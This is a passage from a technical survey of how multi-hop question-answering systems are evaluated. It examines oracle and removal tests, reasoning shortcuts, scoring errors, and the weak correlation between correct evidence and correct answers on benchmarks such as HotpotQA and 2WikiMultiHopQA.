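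Reranking raised accuracy by 25.3 points on cases where the gold passage had been missing, but hardly changed it where the passage was present but the fact was missing. Better evidence selection can therefore raise accuracy by nine points overall and still leave many errors. On the 556 questions for which a trained classifier flagged no missing facts, the system answered only 68.7 percent correctly. The classifier makes mistakes, so some of those questions probably did lack a fact, but other causes must explain at least some of the remaining 31 percent.

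Structured data can have the same problem. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave models facts from the database Wikidata, including the facts each question's reference query uses to reach its answer. The supplied facts contained the answer for 76 of 82 questions in one set, where average answer F1 was 71 percent, but for only 16 of 43 in another, where it was 27 percent. The second set also required more reasoning steps, so missing answers may explain only part of the gap in F1.

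### Misreading evidence and failing to combine it

A model can also have every fact it needs and still not put them together. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, give a simple example with three statements:

- x1 = 100
- x2 = x1
- x3 = x2 + 46

The task is to find x3. Substituting the first statement into the second gives x2 = 100, and substituting that into the third gives x3 = 146. A model answered correctly when the problem was short. When the researchers inserted 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model still wrote that x2 equals 100 and that it needed x2 to find x3. Although this evidence was complete and correct, the model then concluded that it didn't have the value of x2 and answered incorrectly.

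In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated at which stage models fail on long PDF documents with tables and charts. They gave four models the gold pages, then also the locations of the relevant regions, and finally the facts from those regions written out as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.5 percent on the ordinary test. The gold pages raised its accuracy by only 4.1 points, but the written facts raised it to 92.0 percent. The much smaller Ministral3-8B went from 36.2 percent on the ordinary test to 78.6 percent with the written facts.

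The written facts helped all four models more than the pages or the regions did. So the models had less trouble finding the right page than reading it correctly, for instance taking a number from the right row of a table. Feng and colleagues examined nearly 200 errors by hand and found that 76.5 percent of the errors made while extracting facts were misreadings of text or images.

The errors that remain with good evidence depend heavily on the model. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that larger models usually answered correctly when the text contained enough information, while smaller ones often gave a wrong answer or declined to answer. BERT showed the same weakness in the training experiments, getting 26 percent of MultiRC questions wrong when given the evidence that people had marked.

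### Comparison and arithmetic

Some answers are not stated in the evidence and have to be worked out from it. One HotpotQA question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The gold text for LostAlone names Steven Battelle, Alan Williamson and Mark Gibson. The text for Guster names the founding members, Adam Gardner, Ryan Miller and Brian Rosenworcel. A model has to count three names in each passage and compare the totals to answer "yes". If it miscounts either list, it can select exactly the right evidence and still give the wrong answer.

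StrategyQA has harder cases. One question asks whether the average number of peas in a pod would be enough commas for a billion. The gold passages say a pod contains "several peas" and write a billion as 1,000,000,000. The model has to recognize that the question is about the number of commas, count three, and infer that "several" means at least three. Neither passage gives a number of peas, so the model also needs some general knowledge.

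In *DocScope*, wrong answers were common even when the model had largely found and read the evidence correctly. Of these errors, 27.3 percent were mistakes in reasoning or calculation, and 30.3 percent came from misunderstanding the question, for example by comparing the wrong things. Better evidence would not have prevented most of these errors, because the evidence was already good enough.

### Distraction and length

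Irrelevant text can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the evidence is present. In *M³-VQA* (2026), a test with questions about images, models averaged 49.9 percent accuracy when given the exact sentences that support the answer, and 4.8 points lower when given the whole article section containing those sentences. Mo and colleagues saw a similar effect on questions with three steps. Adding passages at every step lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them only where the classifier had flagged a missing fact raised it by 2.1 points.

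Longer inputs can reduce accuracy even without distracting content. Du and colleagues extended ordinary test questions to 30,000 tokens by placing unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 percent. Accuracy also fell when they used blank space instead of essays, and when they prevented the model from attending to the extra text.

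The recitation test was separate from the problem-solving test, so it doesn't prove that the model used the evidence when it answered. The effect also varied between models. With blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks and nothing on simple sums.

Du and colleagues found a partial remedy. They asked GPT-4o to recite the relevant evidence, then placed that text directly before the question in a new, shorter prompt. This improved its results on a long-document test by up to 4 percent. The model already had all the information, but selecting the evidence helped because it shortened the input.

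With short inputs, irrelevant material may hardly matter. Canedo gave six models 50 facts per question and gradually replaced the irrelevant facts about related subjects with facts about unrelated subjects. Answer F1 changed by 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.9 to +3.1. Increasing the number of facts to 200 had no measurable effect either. But F1 fell from 62.7 to 23.1 percent when Canedo replaced all the facts, including the ones that lead to the answer, with facts about something else. For a system that supplies a limited number of short facts, including the needed ones is therefore more important than removing the rest.

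### Right answers marked wrong

Some of the remaining error in an oracle test comes from the scoring. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared automatic scores with human judgements on four datasets, including HotpotQA. If the reference answer is "38" and the model writes "38 years", a person would accept that answer, but its exact match score is 0 and its F1 is 0.67.

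Answers often differ in wording from the reference answer because language models tend to write more than it contains. Mixtral 8x7B scored only 7.1 percent on exact match on the HotpotQA sample, but a language model acting as judge accepted 84.6 percent of its answers. Across the four datasets, the correlation with human judgement was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge. The 2018 HotpotQA model copied its answers from the text, so differences in wording probably lowered its score much less.

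The reference answers can also be wrong. Ho, Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and discarded 39 for this reason. On such questions, a model that reads the gold evidence correctly loses credit for its answer, so better evidence prediction or reasoning would not raise its score.

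## Tests that withhold needed evidence: why answers can still be right

Models often answer correctly without a passage that the question is supposed to require. On HotpotQA, a 2019 model that could read only one paragraph at a time scored within three points of the best systems at the time. GPT-4o later got about 60 percent of HotpotQA questions right even when its search results didn't contain enough information to answer them. Better evidence can't improve accuracy on questions that a model already answers correctly without it.

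In a removal test, the reverse of an oracle test, researchers remove gold evidence and check whether the model's answer is still right. If it is, the answer may have come from a shortcut, parametric memory, a lucky guess or the same fact elsewhere in the text. The result shows only that the model can answer correctly without the removed passage, and the model may still use that passage when it is present.

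### The only animal in ten paragraphs

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by a nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. The intended route is to learn from one gold paragraph that the reserve protects the habitat of bonobos, and then from the other that the bonobo used to be called the "pygmy chimpanzee".

Suppose we remove the paragraph about the reserve. The model still has the bonobo paragraph and eight irrelevant ones, which describe five other parks and reserves, two small islands and a French town. The question asks for an animal's former name. Only the bonobo paragraph describes an animal, and it includes the words "formerly called". A model can therefore answer "pygmy chimpanzee" without identifying which animal lives in the reserve, even with no prior knowledge of bonobos.

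HotpotQA's word-pair search makes this shortcut possible. The question names a reserve but no animal, so the search returns other reserves instead of other animals.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

The bonobo example comes from *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019). They built a BERT model that processes the question with each paragraph separately, so it can't combine facts from two paragraphs. For each paragraph, the model produces an answer and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. Its answer F1 was 67.1 percent, compared with 58.3 for the original HotpotQA model and 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

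People can also answer correctly without all the needed evidence. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which one gold paragraph identifies something that the other describes. With all ten paragraphs, the students' F1 was 87.4 percent. A different group, who didn't see the gold paragraph that lacked the answer, reached 82.1 percent.

The researchers then examined 100 bridge questions to see why one paragraph was often enough.

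| Share | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Only one paragraph offers a suitable answer | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position. |
| 27% | The question does require both paragraphs | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? Several paragraphs mention universities. |
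| 26% | Part of the question is enough | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had only one founder. |
| 8% | The question has only one step | When did the band Poison release a particular album? |
| 4% | The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | – |

The single-paragraph model did much worse on comparison questions that require two facts, such as which of two writers was born first. Its F1 on these was 54.5 percent, close to chance.

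Min and colleagues tried to block the shortcuts with more misleading irrelevant paragraphs. From 50 search results, they chose the eight that the model rated most likely to contain the answer, and the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8 percent. After retraining on paragraphs chosen in the same way, its F1 recovered to 60.1 percent. The model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have learned other clues that work within a single paragraph.

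### Adding a false lead

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, kept the gold evidence and added paragraphs in which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS in 1992. A model can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. The added paragraph describes someone else whom the IFFHS voted "World's Best Defender". Word matching now finds two possible answers, but a model that has identified the father as Peter Schmeichel can still choose the correct one.

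Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. They tested the original HotpotQA model and a new model that processes the question in two steps, each with and without evidence supervision. They also retrained each model on data that included false leads.

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, test with false leads | Training with false leads, ordinary test | Training with false leads, test with false leads |
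|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Original design, evidence supervision | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step model, evidence supervision | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

*Answer exact match, in percent.*

With ordinary training, adding evidence labels raised the original design's score by less than one point on the ordinary test but by 7.3 points on the test with false leads. An ordinary test can therefore miss most of the benefit of evidence labels, because models can already get many answers right by using shortcuts.

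The two-step model was an exception at first, since evidence supervision lowered both of its scores. The sentence labels may have added less because the model had already learned to predict the linking name, such as "Peter Schmeichel", which is a kind of evidence label. When the model was trained with false leads, however, evidence supervision raised its score on the harder test by 6.2 points.

### Shortcuts to the right evidence

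Shortcuts can also lead to the right evidence. In the bonobo example, a model can find one gold paragraph by looking for "Lomako" and the other by looking for an animal. It would then return the right answer and both gold paragraphs without ever connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. Their test for a question with two gold paragraphs works as follows:

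1. Remove the first gold paragraph and record the model's answer, confidence and evidence.
2. Put it back, remove the second and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and combine the two sets of evidence.

If the result is right, the model could have succeeded without seeing both paragraphs together. Trivedi and colleagues applied this test to XLNet, a 2019 language model with an answer F1 of 71.9 percent on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 points of that score, leaving 17.5. Their version of the original HotpotQA model had an F1 of about 60 percent, with roughly the same number of points left over. XLNet's gain over that model therefore came mostly from questions that don't require connecting the paragraphs.

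The joint score had the same problem. XLNet's joint F1 for answers and gold paragraphs was 14 points higher than the older model's, but only three of those points required both paragraphs. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the incomplete inputs, it reached an evidence F1 of 91.2 percent for paragraphs and 75.7 percent for sentences. With complete inputs, its sentence score was 83.9 percent. A model's evidence predictions can therefore closely match the gold evidence even if the model doesn't use one fact to find the other.

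The test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model has learned in training that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos, it can connect this fact to the bonobo paragraph and answer properly, but the test will count the answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They also made a harder version of HotpotQA, in which each question appears once with both gold paragraphs and twice with one missing. The model must recognize which inputs contain enough evidence to answer the question, and it scores zero on the question if it misjudges any of them. The F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 percent on the original dataset to 40.7 percent on this version.

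A model may recognize an incomplete input without following the reasoning. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainCheck* that deleting a passage makes the remaining text less similar to the question. On MuSiQue, a classifier using only surface features such as word overlap and length distinguished complete from incomplete inputs with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.57 when they kept the passage but replaced the linking name. But the new name looked out of place, which left a different clue. On HotpotQA, a language model that judged each passage separately, without seeing the chain of facts, detected the edited inputs with a score of 0.997.

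### Rejecting an answer by default

A model can answer correctly without evidence when its default answer happens to be right. Glockner and colleagues deleted all the gold evidence from the texts in MultiRC, where a model judges whether a proposed answer is right. BERT still rejected 81.8 percent of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 28.4 percent of the right ones.

The first figure is less impressive because BERT also rejected nearly 72 percent of the right answers. About 57 percent of the proposed answers in the test set are wrong, so BERT's two rates would give an accuracy of about 59 percent, only two points better than rejecting everything. Rejecting an answer that the text doesn't support is sensible, but it gives the model credit without showing that it can find the evidence. Glockner and colleagues recommend adding unanswerable questions to such datasets.

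They also found that many MultiRC questions require less evidence than the annotators marked. The gold evidence always has at least two sentences, but three models that each relied on a single sentence all answered the same 2,314 of 4,848 cases correctly. Ordinary BERT had an F1 of 93.3 percent on those cases and 11.8 percent on the 641 that all three models got wrong.

### Training a model to need the evidence

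Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, tried to stop models from answering confidently without evidence. They built three kinds of HotpotQA training input that contain the answer but not all the evidence:

- the sentence with the answer and nothing else
- that sentence with irrelevant paragraphs
- one gold paragraph with one irrelevant paragraph

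A second answer component learns to answer from inputs that lack the needed evidence, and training pushes the main component's predictions away from the second component's. The main component also trains on inputs that contain the evidence. To find that evidence without human labels, the program selects sentences that raise the model's confidence in the right answer when added and lower it when removed. It selected 87 percent of the sentences that people had marked as evidence.

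Lee and colleagues compared their model with a baseline trained on single paragraphs. They also made a challenge set of 1,653 questions that the baseline got completely wrong when it read one paragraph at a time.

| Model and input | Answer F1, all questions | Answer F1, challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, single paragraphs | 68.65 | 0 |
| Baseline, pairs of paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| New model, single paragraphs | 32.61 | 19.81 |
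| New model, pairs of paragraphs | 68.08 | 41.69 |
| New model, selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |

The new model did much worse with single paragraphs, as intended, and better when given all the evidence. The special training inputs explain only part of the improvement. Without them, the version that reads selected sentences still scored 66.42 on all questions and 40.75 on the challenge set, so the inputs added about 3.8 points on each. If they had mainly removed shortcuts, we might expect a larger gain on the challenge set. That set also favours the new model, because Lee and colleagues chose its questions from those the baseline failed on.

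### When the model already knows the answer

Large language models can answer many questions without any documents. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly this way, and LLaMA-3.1 answered 49. Accuracy depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o got 48 percent right on a HotpotQA sample in *Sufficient Context*, while Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B got only 3.5 percent right on MuSiQue.

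*Sufficient Context* examines what happens when a model has some text, but not enough. A text is sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible answer from it, even if that answer is false. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

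Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition to HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
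| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o was only 12 points more accurate with sufficient text than without it. On FreshQA, the gap was 45 points, perhaps because a model can't rely on memory for facts that have changed since its training.

According to *Sufficient Context*, most right answers given with insufficient text came from the model's memory. But many right answers remained after the researchers excluded questions the model could answer without any text. Some were guesses on yes/no questions or choices between two bands. In others, the model combined the text with its own knowledge. For example, one question was which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's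 actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role itself. Whether partial evidence is enough can therefore depend on what the model already knows.

Gemini's labeling mistakes also explain some of the cases, though probably not most. Its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 examples. The published error rates imply that about 8 percent of the texts it labeled insufficient were sufficient.

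On those 115 examples, which the researchers chose to be difficult, the larger models answered only 10 to 23 percent correctly when people had judged the text insufficient. The much higher figures in the table therefore depend partly on which questions were used. Even so, a system that refused to answer whenever its text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. *Sufficient Context* instead uses both the sufficiency rating and the model's confidence to decide when to answer, which raised accuracy on answered questions by 2 to 10 percent.

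### The same fact in several places

A model can also answer correctly after the gold evidence is removed because the text repeats the fact elsewhere. This is rare in HotpotQA, where Trivedi and colleagues found an irrelevant paragraph that could replace a gold one in only 2 of 115 questions. It is much more common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked 154 questions about long PDFs and found that 19.5 percent had an exact copy of a required fact outside the gold evidence. For example, one election report gives the figure 92 percent in two charts and two passages of text, but the annotators marked only one chart as evidence.

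Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose gold evidence was repeated elsewhere in the document. They covered the gold evidence with grey boxes, then also covered every copy they had found. Of 32 right answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, 94 percent stayed right when only the gold evidence was covered, and 53 percent when the copies were covered too. For three smaller models, the ranges were 76 to 86 percent and 20 to 31 percent. Hiding only the gold evidence would therefore make many of these answers look as if they didn't depend on the document when they did.

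Not all the answers that stayed correct in both tests came from memory, because the fact was sometimes still visible in a figure or logo. In a separate set of questions, where the fact had no known copies outside the gold evidence, 19 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers stayed correct when the researchers hid that evidence, but for 14 of them the fact was still somewhere in the input. Hiding every copy can show that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

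### Telling the explanations apart

A single removal test can't distinguish these explanations, but further tests can.

| Explanation | Further test | What the right answer says about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Add a false lead that fits the same clue | It may fail when the text contains another plausible candidate |
| Parametric memory | Ask the question without any text | It knows the fact, but its knowledge may be out of date |
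| Lucky guess | Ask several versions of the question | It may get the next similar question wrong |
| Redundant source | Hide every copy of the fact | It may have read the text correctly, using a passage that the annotators didn't mark |

Asking without any text doesn't fully separate memory from guessing, especially on yes/no questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with an even chance of being right:

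accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

An accuracy of 60 percent would then mean that the model can answer only 20 percent of the questions without guessing. It would get half of the other 80 percent right by luck, and good evidence could still raise its accuracy on that 80 percent.

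## Counts and correlations: how often evidence and answers are right together

In most counts, answers are right more often when the evidence is right too. The difference ranges from almost nothing on one set of altered questions to 41 points on competition mathematics. But even a large difference doesn't show that better evidence would produce more right answers, because easy questions tend to raise both scores.

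### Answer accuracy at different levels of evidence F1

Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, report one of the clearer links between correct evidence and correct answers. For each HotpotQA question, their model, PathFid, writes the title of a paragraph and the numbers of its supporting sentences, does the same for a second paragraph, and then gives the answer. Because this is all one sequence, the model can use its choice of evidence when it writes the answer.

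Yavuz and colleagues grouped questions by evidence F1 and measured answer accuracy in each group. When evidence F1 was zero, PathFid answered only about 30 percent of bridge questions and 10 percent of comparison questions correctly. Accuracy was much higher in the other groups and generally rose with evidence F1. Across all questions, exact match was 65.8 percent.

The lowest band probably contains few questions. Average evidence F1 was 85.7 percent, so at most one question in seven could have scored zero. The 10 percent for comparison questions also looks too low for missing evidence alone to explain. Many of these questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would do better.

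The link is much weaker when we group the same questions by how many sentences the annotators marked.

| Gold sentences | Bridge, answer right | Bridge, evidence exact | Comparison, answer right | Comparison, evidence exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.6 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 63.1 | 30.7 | 68.2 | 43.4 |
| 4 | 66.5 | 26.2 | 63.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 or more | 65.0 | 3.8 | 87.5 | 0.0 |

On bridge questions, the share of predictions that match the evidence exactly falls from 70 to 4 percent as the number of gold sentences grows, while answer accuracy stays between 63 and 67 percent. A longer list of gold sentences is harder to match exactly, but it doesn't seem to make the question harder to answer.

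### The best answers and the best evidence from different models

Comparisons between models are less consistent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced StepReasoner in *Locate Then Ask* and compared its test scores with those of earlier models. StepReasoner finds the sentences for one step of a question, writes and answers a simpler question about them, and then moves to the next step.

| Dataset | Model | Answer exact match | Evidence exact match |
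|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | StepReasoner | 69.66 | 62.99 |
| HotpotQA | HGN-large | 69.22 | 62.76 |
| HotpotQA | ETC-large | 68.12 | 63.25 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | StepReasoner | 80.88 | 83.30 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | NA-Reviewer | 76.73 | 89.61 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | HGN-revise | 71.20 | 69.35 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | CRERC | 69.58 | 82.86 |

On both datasets, StepReasoner had the best answers and another model had the best evidence. The HotpotQA result means little, because ETC-large leads in evidence by only about 19 questions out of 7,405. Across the eight models in the HotpotQA comparison with both evidence and answer scores, the correlation between the scores is 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Without the weakest model, the correlation drops to 0.46.

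On 2WikiMultiHopQA, some systems predicted evidence much better than others but answered less accurately. NA-Reviewer scored 6.3 points higher than StepReasoner on evidence and 4.2 points lower on answers. CRERC scored 13.5 points higher than HGN-revise on evidence, but its answers were slightly less accurate.

These models differ in more than their evidence. NA-Reviewer and CRERC trained on the dataset's entity-level facts, which StepReasoner didn't use. A stronger language model can also raise answer scores much more than evidence scores. On the development questions, replacing a small version of the language model ELECTRA with a large one raised StepReasoner's answer score from 68.11 to 80.23 percent, but its evidence score only from 81.72 to 83.41 percent.

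### Correct facts with wrong answers

Counting question by question within one model avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues did this for the altered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, on which evidence supervision had not helped. They counted entity-level facts as evidence, not supporting sentences.

The table of counts doesn't give the total number of questions, but we can confirm from the accuracy scores that it is 12,576, the size of the altered set. With that total, the first model's 4,109 right answers give 32.67 percent and the second model's 4,300 give 34.19 percent, both matching the reported scores. We calculated the last three rows below from these totals.

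| | Trained on answers and facts | Trained on answers, facts and sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,109 | 4,300 |
| Correct evidence | 6,851 | 6,450 |
| Both | 2,249 | 2,420 |
| Accuracy with correct evidence | 32.8% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy without it | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Difference | 0.3 points | 6.8 points |

For the first model, correct evidence made almost no difference to answer accuracy. If its answers and evidence had been unrelated, we would expect both to be right on about 2,239 questions, and the actual count was 2,249. The second model's gap of 6.8 points is too large to be chance variation among the questions. But this model answered more questions correctly than the first while producing fewer correct sets of facts.

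Ho and colleagues write that correct evidence contributed to the right answer in 32.8 and 37.5 percent of cases. Its actual contribution was smaller, because the models answered almost as many questions correctly without it.

The link was much stronger on ordinary questions. On the regular test set, the model trained on all three tasks gave the correct answer to 74.05 percent of questions and the correct facts for 45.75 percent. Its answer, facts and sentences were all correct on 39.30 percent. Its answer accuracy when the facts were correct was therefore at least 39.30 ÷ 45.75, or 85.9 percent. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was at most 64.1 percent, a gap of at least 21.8 points.

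One of the altered questions suggests why the gap shrank. It asks whether Montréal/Les Cèdres Airport and Flying J Ranch Airport are in different countries. The model correctly placed one in Canada and the other in the United States, then answered "no", which would be correct for the more familiar question of whether they are in the same country. The model may have learned to produce the facts and the answer separately, each from patterns in the training questions. If so, the two would agree until a change in wording made one of those patterns give the wrong result.

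### Supported answers and correct answers

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer a question and cite one Wikipedia paragraph. Five people rated each response to a sample of 1,000 questions, and a response counted as supported if most of them judged that the paragraph fully supported the answer. Across systems, the correlation between this rating and exact match was 0.45.

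The correlation between evidence and answer scores depends heavily on which systems are compared. Across the 16 systems with both scores in the paper's tables of system variants, the correlation is 0.68. Without the weakest system, it is only 0.25. Pairs of systems that differ in a single design choice are more informative.

| Change | Answer exact match | Supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the best of 50 passages instead of the top search result | 53.3 → 53.3 | 51.0 → 63.3 |
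| Read and cite only the top passage instead of using all 50 | 53.3 → 41.1 | 63.3 → 65.5 |
| Choose example questions for the prompt from the full training set instead of from 64 | 39.5 → 49.5 | 51.9 → 55.6 |

The first change improved the evidence by 12 points but did not change the answers, because the system chose its citation after it had answered. Restricting the system to one passage made its answers slightly better supported but much less accurate. Better example questions raised accuracy by 10 points and support by less than 4.

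Some of the mismatch comes from the scoring. Bohnet and colleagues examined the disagreements and found answers worded differently from the reference, outdated reference answers, and questions with several valid answers. The system that read only the top passage had 65.5 percent of its answers supported but only 41.1 percent marked correct. So at least 24.4 percent of its answers were supported but failed the exact-match test, and many of those may have been acceptable.

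### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) counted how often language models reached right answers through flawed reasoning. It collected 10,734 written solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from HotpotQA, a set of maths problems and a set of school science questions. Depending on the model, 50 to 69 percent of the right answers had flawed reasoning. Of the three question sets, HotpotQA had the highest average, at 67.9 percent.

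A language model scored each step as 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged these scores and called a solution flawed if the average was below 0.8. The result therefore depends on length:

- one wrong step out of four gives 0.75, which counts as flawed
- one wrong step out of five gives 0.80, which passes
- two wrong steps out of ten also give 0.80, which passes

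A long solution can pass even if a wrong step invalidates its argument, while a two-step solution fails because of one partial flaw. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but doesn't report how the 50 to 69 percent would change at the other thresholds.

The judging also has problems. The main text describes three judges that used the three-level scale, but the supplement lists two different models and a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no". Under that prompt, the judge decides whether a given context supports the step. A true statement from the model's parametric memory could fail this test, which matters on HotpotQA because three of the four experimental conditions gave the model no supporting text. The reported agreement of 0.657 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) is between language models, which could all be wrong in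 the same way.

The study gives no flaw rate for wrong answers, so even if every judgement were correct, we couldn't use it to determine whether flawed reasoning goes with wrong answers. If the rate for wrong answers were also about 60 percent, knowing whether the reasoning was flawed would barely help predict whether the answer was right, whereas a rate of 95 percent would mean a strong link.

### Defects in right and wrong mathematics solutions

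*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports defect rates for both right and wrong solutions. The language model nemotron-3-super attempted each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, 64 times. A "jury" of four other language models then listed the defects in each of the 1,920 solutions and rated how serious they were. Right solutions had an average of 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, the most serious grade. Wrong solutions had an average of 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal.

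An average of about one defect doesn't mean that a typical right solution had one. The published totals give these counts for defects of at least minor severity.

| | No defect found | At least one defect found |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1,031 | 505 |
| Wrong answer | 12 | 372 |

Two-thirds of the right solutions had no such defect, and the rest had about three each. The model was right in 98.8 percent of the solutions without a defect and 57.6 percent of those with defects.

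The link may be so strong partly because these problems have whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. A model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice science question, but serious errors in a long calculation usually lead to the wrong number. The solutions also give the full reasoning, whereas HotpotQA's gold sentences leave the reasoning to the reader.

The jury may also make the link look stronger than it is. Its members see the problem and the final answer along with the reasoning, so a juror that can solve the problem can detect a wrong answer and may then look harder for a mistake. Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that the defects are the jury's judgements, not established facts. On another set of competition problems, where people had marked the errors, a jury of the same four models plus nemotron-3-super found 75 percent of the faulty steps. About 20 percent of the steps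 it flagged were ones people had considered correct.

### When people disagree about the evidence

Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. Yang and colleagues noted that HotpotQA's crowd workers agreed less about evidence than about answers, but this isn't true of every dataset. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, had three graduate students answer each of 100 questions. On average, they matched the reference answer 80.67 percent of the time, the gold sentences 85.33 percent, and the entity-level facts only 57.67 percent. Ho and colleagues' count uses the entity-level facts as evidence, so some of the evidence marked wrong there may have been acceptable.

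People can also disagree about whether a piece of evidence is needed. In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), crowd workers saw a fact and the documents that were supposed to establish it. One fact was that the footballer Witold Cichy is a citizen of Poland. The first document calls him a Polish footballer born in Wodzisław Śląski, and the second places that town in Poland. A reader who takes "Polish" as enough doesn't need the second document. The workers' agreement, on the same scale from chance to perfect, was only 0.281 on whether a fact required one document or several, and 0.253 on whether the fact followed from the texts at all.

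Raters can agree more about written rationales, but their agreement is still far from perfect. Three researchers who rated 100 rationales for *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (2024) had an average agreement of 0.56.

Random mistakes in the evidence labels make a link look weaker. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of questions when its evidence is good and 60 percent when it is bad, with equal numbers of each. If the annotators mislabel a fifth of each group, the group marked "good" will be a mixture of four parts good evidence and one part bad:

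- accuracy when marked good = 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 percent
- accuracy when marked bad = 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64 percent

The true gap of 20 points then appears as 12. Mistakes that depend on the answer can instead inflate the gap. If a judge is lenient with the reasoning behind right answers and strict with the reasoning behind wrong ones, a gap can appear where none exists.

An automatic judge can also be reliable for comparing whole systems and unreliable for comparing individual questions. For the judge that Bohnet and colleagues tested, the correlation with human ratings was 0.96 across systems, but much lower and more variable across questions within a system. A judge's random errors can largely cancel out in a system's average, but they remain in a count of how often an answer and its evidence are both right.

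### How difficulty can create a link

A hard question may involve an unfamiliar name or a confusing sentence that leads a model to select the wrong evidence and, separately, to give the wrong answer. In the following invented example, evidence has no effect on answers.

| Questions | Evidence right | Accuracy with right evidence | Accuracy with wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 800 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
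| 1,000 hard | 200 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

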